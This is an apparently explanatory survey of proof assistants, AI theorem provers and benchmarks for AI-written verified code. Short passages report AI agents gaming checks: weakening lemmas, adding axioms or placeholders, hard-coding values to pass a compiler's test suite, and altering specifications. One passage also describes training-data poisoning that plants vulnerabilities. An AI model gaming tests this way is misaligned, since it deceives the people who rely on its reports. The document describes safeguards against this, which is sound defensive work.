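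Gross, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine*, measured how slow proof assistants can become on Fiat Cryptography, a Rocq project that generates proved code for arithmetic on very large numbers. The generated code gets longer as the numbers take up more machine words. With one of Rocq's standard rewriting tactics, one word took 100 seconds, two took 10 minutes and three took 3.5 hours. At four words, the tactic ran out of memory after using more than 60 gigabytes. A carefully tuned alternative handled four words in 70 minutes. By extrapolation, it would have needed 11 hours for five words, the smallest case of practical use, and more than a thousand times the age of the universe for 17. Lean was about 30% faster on one word but had not finished two words after four hours.

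Part of the slowness comes from repetition. To turn f(f(x)) into g(g(x)) with the rule f(x) = g(x), the proof first replaces the inner f and then the outer one, and it writes out g(x) again at each stage. If a program has n statements and its proof takes n steps, each copying an expression of length n, the proof grows with n². Rocq (formerly Coq) also copied lists of the variables in scope and spent time on partial matches that failed. Gross and Erbsen argue in *10 Years of Superlinear Slowness in Coq* that such bottlenecks almost always lie in parts of the system that have little to do with the theorem, so knowing the mathematics did not help users fix them.

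Gross and colleagues avoided the problem with *proof by reflection*. They wrote a rewriting program inside Rocq, proved once that its results are always correct, and then let the kernel run it instead of checking a separate proof of every rewrite. A command-line version of the new tool was about 1,000 times faster, and it could generate the 17-word code in under four minutes. This works well for a fixed kind of task, but each kind needs a new program and a new proof that it is correct.

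### SymM and grind

Erbsen later reduced the scaling problem to a small challenge. A program reads a number into b, copies it to a, and then repeats two statements n times:

```
a := a + a
a := a − b
```

Doubling a and subtracting b leaves a unchanged, because a and b are equal. Proving that a still holds the input at the end takes no ingenuity, so the challenge measures only how much work the proof assistant adds per statement. With Lean's usual tactics, proof time grew faster than n. Lean's developers responded by building SymM, a framework for proof tools that process long programs. It first appeared in Lean's February 2026 release. On a version of the challenge, SymM's running time grew in proportion to n up to n = 1,000, the largest size in Lean's published results. According to *sym interactive mode* (2026), SymM processes more than 4,000 program steps in under a second on Erbsen's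 benchmarks, while other systems cannot handle 20.

Much of SymM's gain comes from giving up flexibility. An unfinished Lean proof contains gaps, each with a list of the variables and assumptions available there. When an ordinary tactic fills a gap, Lean searches the inserted expression to make sure that it uses only what is on the list. This check can take substantial computation because tactics can remove items from the lists. SymM forbids removal, so the lists only grow and Lean needs to look up only the newest variable in the expression. According to Lean's documentation, this reduces the complexity of key operations from O(n log n) to O(1), so the work they require no longer depends on the size of the problem. SymM also remembers assumptions it has already processed instead of reprocessing them for every goal.

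SymM shares much of its machinery with `grind`, a Lean tactic modelled on SMT solvers. `grind` collects facts, groups expressions that must be equal, and uses patterns to decide when to apply a general rule. Suppose that f(g(x)) = x for every x, and that f(a) = b and a = g(c). `grind` puts a and g(c) in the same group, so f(a) and f(g(c)) must also be equal. Since f(g(c)) matches the pattern f(g(x)), `grind` applies the rule to get f(g(c)) = c, and so b = c. An SMT solver would reason in much the same way, but `grind` also produces a proof for Lean's kernel to check.

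The kernel checks a proof once it is found, but doesn't make the search for one more reliable. *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) found that a change to `grind`'s heuristics that helps one proof can break another. The same weakness makes solver-backed proofs unstable. `grind` is also less powerful than a full solver. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) found that it proved about half as many problems on integers and natural numbers as the solver cvc5 did when Lean accepted cvc5's answers unchecked.

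*Velvet*, by Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison between this approach and a conventional verifier. They selected 27 programs with loops from a public benchmark collection and verified them in both Velvet and Dafny. In Velvet, `grind` was enough for the automatic part of 26 programs, and the other, a test for prime numbers, also needed cvc5. Six programs needed manual proofs, the same six in both tools. These proofs were 4.9 times shorter in Velvet on average, because Lean's library already contained many of the facts they needed. However, Velvet took 3.67 times as long as Dafny on average, mostly because of fixed overhead such as starting Lean.

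Those measurements were made before Velvet moved to SymM, the new framework with which it overtook Dafny on most of the 27 programs. The programs average 23 lines, including their specifications and proofs, so neither comparison is much evidence of how Velvet would perform on programs of thousands of lines. A tool that generates verification conditions for programs written in Lean provides better evidence on scaling. Its developers rebuilt it on SymM, and Lean's June release notes (2026) report that it became more than 100 times faster on some benchmarks, though these were artificial.

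### seL4 and CompCert

Long before these tools existed, two projects showed that people could verify substantial software in a proof assistant. In 2009, researchers in Sydney completed an Isabelle proof about seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). They wrote an abstract specification of what the system should do and proved that the C code always behaves as the specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

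According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof covered 7,500 of the system's 8,700 lines of C and left out 600 lines of assembly and the code that starts the system. The proof was 200,000 lines long, all written by hand, or about 27 lines for every verified line of C. The project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and developing new tools. Kleppmann's figure of 20 person-years covers only the verification. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the result to the compiled machine code and proved that seL4 enforces its access rules.

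CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is that if CompCert compiles a C program whose behaviour the language defines, the resulting assembly code behaves as the source program allows. This excludes programs with errors such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert translates the program through a series of intermediate languages, and the proof shows that each translation preserves the program's behaviour. The theorem does not cover everything around these translations, and testers found bugs in the unproved parts.

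Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert had about 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken three person-years. About 14% of the lines were the compiler and 76% were proof, or roughly five lines of proof for each line of compiler. This ratio is much lower than seL4's, partly because the researchers wrote the compiler in Rocq's own language and could reason about it directly, while the seL4 team had to reason about C, with its pointers and shared memory. Gross and colleagues estimate that verification projects typically need 10 to 100 lines of specification and proof for every line of code.

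## How AI systems find proofs, and how proving resembles planning

Finding a proof is a planning problem. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In a proof assistant, the state is the list of statements left to prove, each with its available assumptions. An action is a tactic, often one that applies a known lemma. The plan succeeds when the list is empty.

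The proof about the length of two joined lists, for example, is a plan with nine steps. One is an induction, which leaves two goals, and the other eight are rewrites. At each goal the prover can choose among many tactics and needs only one that works, but if a tactic leaves two goals, the prover has to prove both. Programs that search for proofs often record the alternative tactics, and the goals that must all be proved, in an *AND–OR tree*.

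### Why blind search fails

Suppose b tactics are possible at every step and the shortest proof takes d steps. A program that tries every sequence of tactics may have to go through b^d of them. With ten tactics and 20 steps, that is 10²⁰ sequences, which would take about three million years at a million per second. Each further step multiplies the time by ten.

A well-chosen intermediate lemma greatly shortens the search. If the lemma lies halfway along the proof, the program can look for a ten-step proof of the lemma and then for a ten-step proof of the theorem from the lemma. It tries at most 2 × 10¹⁰ sequences, which takes less than six hours. Three evenly spaced lemmas divide the proof into four stretches of five steps, and the search takes less than half a second. In general, dividing a proof of d steps, with b options at each step, into k equal stretches reduces the maximum number of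 sequences from b^d to k·b^(d/k).

Somebody still has to find the lemmas, and a bad guess can waste a whole search because the lemma may be false, and so unprovable, or true but unhelpful. Even so, the program in the example could try almost five billion candidates for the halfway lemma before doing as much work as a blind search.

Ranking the tactics also shrinks the search. If a model could narrow each choice from ten tactics to the best two, a 20-step proof would have only 2²⁰ possible sequences, about a million. But the model might drop a tactic the proof needs. If it keeps the right one 95% of the time at each step, it keeps all 20 only 36% of the time. A practical system therefore has to be able to return to tactics it ranked low at first.

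### Tree search with a learned guide

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that became known in 2024, ranks tactics with a neural network and tries them out in Lean. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain, the network reads the open goals as text and produces two outputs. The *policy* proposes tactics and gives each a probability. The *value* estimates how many steps remain. The search then repeats three operations:

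1. Selection: starting from the original theorem, the program follows the highest-scoring tactic at each state until it reaches a state that it has not yet explored.
2. Expansion: the network proposes tactics for this state and Lean runs them. The program discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same goals.
3. Backpropagation: the program passes the value of the new state back along the path and updates the scores of the tactics that led there.

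Leaving out a small adjustment to the probabilities, the score of tactic a in state s is:

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q(s, a) is high if few steps seem to remain after tactic a, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to that tactic. N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen any tactic in state s, N(s, a) is the number of times it has chosen a there, and c(s) sets the weight of exploration. If the search keeps choosing other tactics, N(s) grows while N(s, a) does not, so the score of a rises until the search tries it.

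When a tactic leaves several goals, AlphaProof's search favours the one that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any goal fails. AlphaProof measures the remaining work by the longest branch rather than the total number of steps, which encourages it to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. A halfway lemma is so effective because it splits a proof in the same way.

The researchers trained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A language model also translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove as further practice. Even wrong translations were usable, because Lean could still check a proof or disproof of the resulting statement.

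On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of computing per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 43.7% with 12 hours. It took 360 times as much search to gain about ten percentage points, which is unsurprising because, with ten choices per step, 360 times the work reaches less than three steps deeper. Training made a larger difference. The final network solved about 30% of the problems with 300 rounds of search, and earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

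For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and trained on them before trying the original again. This raised the share of problems solved to 58.3%, using 500 chip-days per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of this training on each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

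### Writing the lemmas first

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, grew out of a method that writes the intermediate lemmas first. A general language model explains in ordinary language how the proof might go and turns this into a Lean outline. Each lemma in the outline has the placeholder `sorry` where its proof should be. For the theorem that n(n + 1) is always even, an outline might look like this:

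```
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h1 : n % 2 = 0 ∨ n % 2 = 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : n % 2 = 0 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h3 : n % 2 = 1 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  exact h1.elim h2 h3
```

The lemma `h1` states that n leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 2, while `h2` and `h3` handle the two cases. The last line combines them. Each `sorry` becomes a separate problem, which a smaller model tries to solve using the lemmas above it. If it solves them all, the pieces form a complete proof.

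In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of problems that the small model could not solve whole, although it could prove every lemma in the outline. They combined the lemma proofs into full proofs and used these to train a large model that plans and proves by itself. Early in the next stage of training, its proofs often departed from the lemmas it had planned. When Ren and colleagues penalised such departures, accuracy improved, especially on theorems that need many steps. The outlines therefore seem to have helped the model find proofs.

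The large model solved 61.9% of the problems on a standard test of competition mathematics on its first attempt, 82.4% within 32 attempts and 88.9% within 8,192. If each attempt had a 61.9% chance of solving any given problem, 32 attempts would solve practically all of them. Some problems evidently remain unsolved however many times the model starts over, so it needs a way to learn from failed attempts.

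### Repairing whole proofs

A language model can write a whole proof, submit it to the proof assistant and use the error message to revise it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that returns the line where the proof failed, the error message and the goal that was open at that point. Suppose an attempt to prove "if P and Q, then Q and P" ends by using the assumption P to prove the goal Q. Aria identifies the faulty step and shows that Q is still open, so the model can look for the assumption Q instead. Aria's feedback is close to the stepwise feedback that de Moura recommends for AI systems.

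Earlier systems often combined such repairs with a fixed procedure for choosing lemmas, splitting goals or backtracking. Aria leaves these choices to a *coding agent*, a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and choose its next step. Its main experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. According to Kan and colleagues, the agent often looked for a similar lemma in the same project and adapted its proof, as a human expert would.

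An agent that can edit files can also cheat, for example by weakening the lemma. Aria therefore checks that the lemma is still there and unchanged, and rejects placeholders and new axioms. It also stops any tactic that runs for more than five minutes. The agent can retry up to 30 times, and it keeps a record of its earlier attempts.

Kan and colleagues tested Aria on three finished Rocq projects, deleting the proofs but leaving the statements of the lemmas. The agent had no internet access and could not recover the old proofs from the project's history. In a fourth test, it proved lemmas that nobody had yet carried over from Rocq to Lean. Aria proved every lemma in all four:

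| Project | Lemmas, all proved | Proved on first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Proofs about Rust's standard libraries | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, a theory of regular languages | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Part of the Lean version of Iris | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the reglang lemmas. Iris is a harder test, since a single lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove. Aria proved all 4,257 Iris lemmas in about 380 hours of model time, without human help.

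The Rocq projects are public, so Claude may have seen their proofs in training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial cases, Aria's proofs of the Iris lemmas differ from the originals. The Lean lemmas are better evidence against memorisation, although proofs of the corresponding facts existed in Rocq. The comparison with earlier provers changes both the model and the method, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from letting the agent choose its own strategy.

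The experts who wrote these projects had also done much of the planning. They had chosen the definitions and divided the work into thousands of lemmas, and Aria received all of these. The agent did better when the work was divided into smaller pieces. On the first attempt, it proved 90.3% of the 72 lemmas in the Lean version of three Iris files, compared with 75.5% of the 49 lemmas in the Rocq version of the same material. Stronger models also handled long proofs better than weaker ones. The open model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in a file with short proofs but often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines, while Opus 4.7 completed proofs of more than 200 lines.

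### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Two projects in the second half of 2026 left much more of the planning to AI systems. In August, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof from 1995, but they had to state and prove the many facts that a human reader would take for granted or look up.

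Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that agents working without the platform had also duplicated each other's work. The graph gave them a shared list of open goals, which Lean provides within a single proof but not for a project of this size.

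Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. The agents were worse at estimating time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the fifth morning their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, which they finished that evening. They also underestimated some work. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, until another noticed that its proof depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months.

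The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with Claude, with no published proof to follow. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

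Claude had failed on an earlier attempt, although Anthropic reports that the attempt led to a new result on a related question. Alpöge chose the initial route for the successful proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

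Choosing a good route can shorten a search as much as finding a good lemma, so Alpöge's contribution may have been essential. But he credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. The project is strong evidence that an AI system can find decisive steps in a new proof and carry the argument through millions of lines, but weaker evidence that it could have chosen the route on its own.

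### Plans derived from proofs

The link between proving and planning also works in the other direction: a theorem prover can produce a plan. Cordell Green showed how in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969). He described the world as a series of situations, and each action as a function that turns one situation into the next. Suppose a robot is in room A, from which a door leads to room B, and another door leads from B to C. Writing s₀ for the initial situation, the axioms are:

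- at(A, s₀)
- for every s, at(A, s) ⇒ at(B, go(B, s))
- for every s, at(B, s) ⇒ at(C, go(C, s))

The prover must show that there is a situation s in which at(C, s) holds. It derives at(B, go(B, s₀)) from the first two axioms, then uses the third to derive at(C, go(C, go(B, s₀))). The proof has constructed the situation go(C, go(B, s₀)), which, read from the inside out, is the plan to go to B and then to C.

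These axioms describe what an action changes but not what it leaves alone. If the robot moves from room A to room B while holding a key, they don't imply that it still has the key. With 100 facts and 20 actions, the prover might need almost 2,000 extra axioms to specify what stays the same. Researchers call this the *frame problem*. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided much of it in their planner STRIPS by assuming that an action changes only what its description lists.

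In *Planning as Satisfiability* (1992), Henry Kautz and Bart Selman fixed the number of steps in a plan and wrote one logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan of that length exists. The formula has a true-or-false variable for every fact at every moment and for every action at every step. It requires the starting facts to hold at the beginning and the goal to hold at the end. An action can happen only when its preconditions hold, and a fact can change only if some action changes it.

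For the robot, the formula for one step has no solution, which proves that no one-step plan exists. The formula for two steps has a solution in which "go to B" is true at step one and "go to C" at step two. The propositional solvers in today's program verifiers do the same kind of search, but a verifier succeeds when there is no solution, while a planner needs one.

Green's method and the method of Kautz and Selman both require a complete formal description of the available actions and their effects. Given such a description, a better prover can be a better planner. This does not show that a language model that is good at proofs will also plan well when nobody has written one.

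### Does skill at proving carry over?

General coding agents provide some evidence that skill at proving is related to skill at planning. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an essay published by the software research company Galois, describes using Claude Code in 2025 to formalise in Lean a research paper on concurrent programs. It attributes Claude Code's success to long-term planning, splitting up tasks, software engineering and ordinary mathematics. Specialised provers had been little help, because proving individual theorems was only a small part of the work. The agent also had to choose definitions, break theorems into lemmas and reorganise the project when an earlier decision turned out badly. However, newer models may be better at both planning and proving just because they are better at most things.

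There is also some evidence that training on mathematics helps with code verification. The Indian Express article *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that the start-up Axiom trained a prover on mathematical proofs and then got high scores on a standard test of code verification. The result is the company's own claim, and the two tasks are similar, since provers for code and for mathematics can use the same language, tactics and checker. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in the same article that one cannot always specify what it means for code to be correct.

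Most planning differs sharply from proving. Lean shows the whole state of a proof, and applying the same tactic to the same state normally gives the same result. Hubert and colleagues compare proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment. In that environment, AlphaProof can return to any earlier state and doesn't have to commit to a step until it has a complete proof. An agent that buys goods or changes a customer's records may not know all the relevant facts, and it cannot always undo what it has done.

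Exact feedback and retries without penalty can make an unreliable system reliable. Suppose a task has 200 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a chance to correct mistakes, it completes the task only 13% of the time. If a checker catches every mistake and the agent has three independent attempts at each step, it succeeds 99.98% of the time. A high success rate at proving is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would do without the checker. When people can state a task's rules formally, software can check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, which restores part of this advantage.

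Agents working on proofs also have trouble with the parts of the job that Lean does not check. In the Galois project, the agent often got stuck on changes that affected much of the code, such as redefining a basic type. Its worst mistakes were conceptual and caused no error message. It wrote the mistaken idea into comments and later relied on them, and an expert had to fix the result. Galois concluded that the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. More than 60% of the Lean code was definitions, and Lean could not check whether they matched the ideas in the original paper.

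## AI systems that write code together with its proof

Coding agents that can prove lemmas about other people's programs can also try to prove that their own programs are correct. Several researchers want this to become the normal way of producing software with AI. A person writes a formal specification, an AI system returns code with a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small checker accepts or rejects the result. Nobody has to trust the AI system, because the check is the same whoever wrote the code and proof.

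Pairing code with a proof predates language models. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to run untrusted code safely inside an operating system, such as filters that pick out certain network packets. In the scheme described in Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the receiving computer has a published safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. The receiver generates a verification condition from the code and the policy, then checks that the proof establishes it. Tampering with the code in transit normally changes the condition, so the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy.

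Necula's policies mainly concerned memory safety, for which a compiler could often write the proofs. Proving that a program does everything it should is much harder, and the current proposals depend on AI systems to find those proofs.

### Three arguments for proved AI code

Kleppmann argues on economic grounds that AI will make proofs cheap enough to be worth having. He adds that developers have had less reason to pay for proofs because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Once proofs are cheap, he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. He expects programmers to stop reading such code, just as they don't read the machine code compilers produce. But a compiler's input largely determines what the program does, while a specification can leave a lot open, so skipping the code is safe only for the behaviour the specification covers.

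In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura argues that someone who poisons a model's training data could plant subtle vulnerabilities in everything the model writes, designed to pass the usual tests. Models also fit their code to tests without any attacker. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks, which contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. Hard-coding fails when the code must be proved correct for every input, although a model can still exploit a weak specification. De Moura also wants the checker to be independent of the AI's supplier, since a company that provided both would have a conflict of interest.

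He expects proof to speed up development as well. Companies now spend months or years testing and certifying chips, aircraft parts and medical devices, and he thinks proved code could shorten this to weeks. Proofs also make it easier to combine components. Two parts that pass their own tests may still fail together, but if each is proved to meet a shared specification, engineers can check them separately and rely on the combination.

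In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) goes further and proposes not deploying the most powerful neural networks. People would instead use them to discover new algorithms, and the networks would then write out what they had learned as ordinary software with proofs. Tegmark argues that if a scientist found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, we would ask for the code and verify it instead of putting the scientist at the controls. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted this way.

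Tegmark's evidence for that conjecture is the progress of *vericoding*, his term for having an AI system produce code and a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. He offers no experiment to support the conjecture, and the results he cites mostly concern short programs that came with specifications. He also says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof. That may be true of a minimal proof checker, but his group's best results were in Dafny, whose users must trust the far larger solver Z3.

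### Draft, verify, repair

AI systems rarely write a correct program and a complete proof in one go, so they work in a loop. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give a small Dafny program that shows why. It looks for the first position of x in an array a, and returns the length of a if x does not occur. Suppose an AI system receives the three postconditions and submits this draft:

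```
find(a, x) returns i
    ensures 0 ≤ i ≤ length(a)
    ensures i < length(a) ⇒ a[i] = x
    ensures for every k, 0 ≤ k < i ⇒ a[k] ≠ x

    i := 0
    while i < length(a)
        invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ length(a)
    do
        if a[i] = x then return i
        i := i + 1
```

The code is correct, but the verifier rejects it. It reports that it could not prove the third postcondition, either at the early return or after the loop. The invariant keeps i within the array but carries no information about the elements the loop has already passed. The AI system can repair this by adding a second invariant:

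for every k, 0 ≤ k < i ⇒ a[k] ≠ x

This holds at the start, when i is 0 and there are no earlier elements. Each pass preserves it, because the program adds 1 to i only after finding that a[i] is not x. With this invariant, the verifier can prove all three postconditions.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of the loop. Its software sends the model a file with gaps for the code and the proof, inserts the model's answers and runs the verifier. If verification fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five times. The software also rejects answers containing commands such as `assume(false)`, from which a verifier can conclude anything. Ma and colleagues instead let their agent choose, for up to 20 turns, whether to run the verifier, execute the program on an input, check its own work for forbidden changes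 or submit an answer.

### Training a model against a verifier

Developers can also use the verifier to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. For code, the reward usually depends on passing tests, so a model can earn it with a program that fails on other inputs. In work from October 2026, Ma and colleagues based the reward on a verifier's reports instead.

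The obvious reward is 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else. But their training method compares several attempts at the same task, eight for the largest model, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt lacked only a single invariant. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit for the share of proof obligations that the program meets:

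Ω = Σ w_c · (N_c − e_c)/N_c ÷ Σ w_c

Here c is a kind of obligation, such as postconditions or array bounds. N_c is the number of obligations of that kind, e_c is the number the verifier could not prove, and w_c is the kind's weight. If e_c exceeds N_c, that kind counts as 0. Suppose a task has three postconditions with weight 1 and two array-bounds obligations with weight 0.5. A program that fails only one postcondition gets Ω = (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.78.

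The researchers fix the numbers N_c before the model starts, so it gains nothing by adding trivial obligations such as the invariant "true". They add 2 points for a complete and honest proof, and subtract 1 for changing the specification and 3 for assuming something that the model should have proved. The possible scores are:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
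| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A "proof" that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

Most models are worse at writing proofs than code, so Ma and colleagues first trained a copy of the model only to add annotations to correct programs. They then froze this copy and used it as an assistant. Whenever the main model submitted a program, the assistant rewrote the program's annotations, and the score came from the better version.

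They tested the method on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, using tasks they had kept out of training. The table gives the share of tasks that an open model with 35 billion parameters completed:

| Training | Adding annotations to given code | Writing code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating finished proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
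| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made little difference when the model only had to add annotations, but a large difference when it also had to write the code. The assistant accounts for a small part of the gain, since a model trained without it still reached 88.7%. Imitation made the model worse. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because finished proofs do not show how to repair a failed one.

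The figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested several stages of each training run and reported the one that did best on the held-out tasks. However, the model also improved on programs in Verus, which it had not encountered in this training. Its success rate at writing Verus code and proofs rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, so some of what it learned applied beyond Dafny.

### The benchmarks of 2024 and 2025

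The original DafnyBench test, which covers proving alone, is now close to solved. It gives a model 782 verified programs with their annotations removed, and the model must restore enough annotations for Dafny to accept each program again. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the best model in June 2024, Claude 3 Opus, managed 68%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 later completed 95.4% of the held-out tasks in experiments by Ma and colleagues.

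VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, tests whether a model can write the specification and the code as well as the proof. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in its published results, usually wrote correct code but found a proof for only 4.9% of the tasks, with one attempt at each.

The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues, also from 2025, is much larger. It has 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and many are machine translations from one language to another. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition requires every digit to be 0 or 1, and the postcondition requires the result to be a valid binary number equal to the sum of the inputs.

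The researchers tested nine models on the tasks that passed their quality checks:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

The often-quoted results of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so no single model achieved them. The Lean figure also leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8%. Part of the difference between languages comes from the tools, since Verus requires proofs about overflow that Dafny does not, and Lean leaves more of the proof to the model. The models also received Lean's open goals at most five times per task, or ten on the hardest set, instead of after every step. Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines, so these results do not show whether AI systems can verify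 a large program.

### Whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) extends the task from single functions to repositories, collections of files that form one piece of software. Its 43 Lean repositories are based on existing projects in Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq, and include smart contracts, distributed systems and data structures. Across all the repositories, an agent receives the data types, the signatures of 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. It must write every function and prove every specification, with 90 minutes for each repository.

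The parts depend on one another, as an example based on a bank shows. One specification requires that if an account does not exist and the program creates it, its balance is 0. The proof involves the three functions that check for an account, create one and look up a balance. If the agent changes how the program stores accounts, proofs throughout the repository may fail.

GPT-5.5, at the highest reasoning effort tested, completed 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed two. When given finished code and asked only to prove it correct, the same three configurations completed 25, 10 and two. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent in either version of the test.

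The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. It finished most repositories because its failures were clustered. If they had been scattered at random, it would almost never have finished an average repository, which has 63 specifications. Nine of its 16 incomplete repositories had more than ten specifications left, and the unproved specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants. According to Ye and colleagues, the agents tended to try to prove such specifications one by one instead of building a library of shared lemmas. In the repositories that agents completed, such helper lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the proof text.

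Aria did not face this difficulty, because experts had already divided its projects into lemmas. Vero's time limit also mattered, since the two Claude models were still adding proofs when it expired.

Agents that write their own code can choose code that is easy to prove correct. In five cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications, and then proved all 250 of them. When they had to use the original algorithms, they proved only 201. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which was allowed because the specifications did not include speed.

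### Real issues from existing software

Vero's agents are given specifications, but a programmer usually starts from an informal description such as "part of my histogram is cut off". *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) studies this situation using 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark in which an agent has to change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. George Ma, who led this work, also led the training experiment.

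For each issue, an automated pipeline wrote a formal specification, a corrected program and a proof. For the histogram, the specification requires a box that contains every point of the plot, with each side touching at least one point. Verifying an entire plotting library would be impractical, so the proof covers only the changed code and relies on axioms about the functions it calls. The proof applies to a model of the correction written in a verification language, not to the Python code. Ma and colleagues used tests and AI auditors to check that the model matches the Python code.

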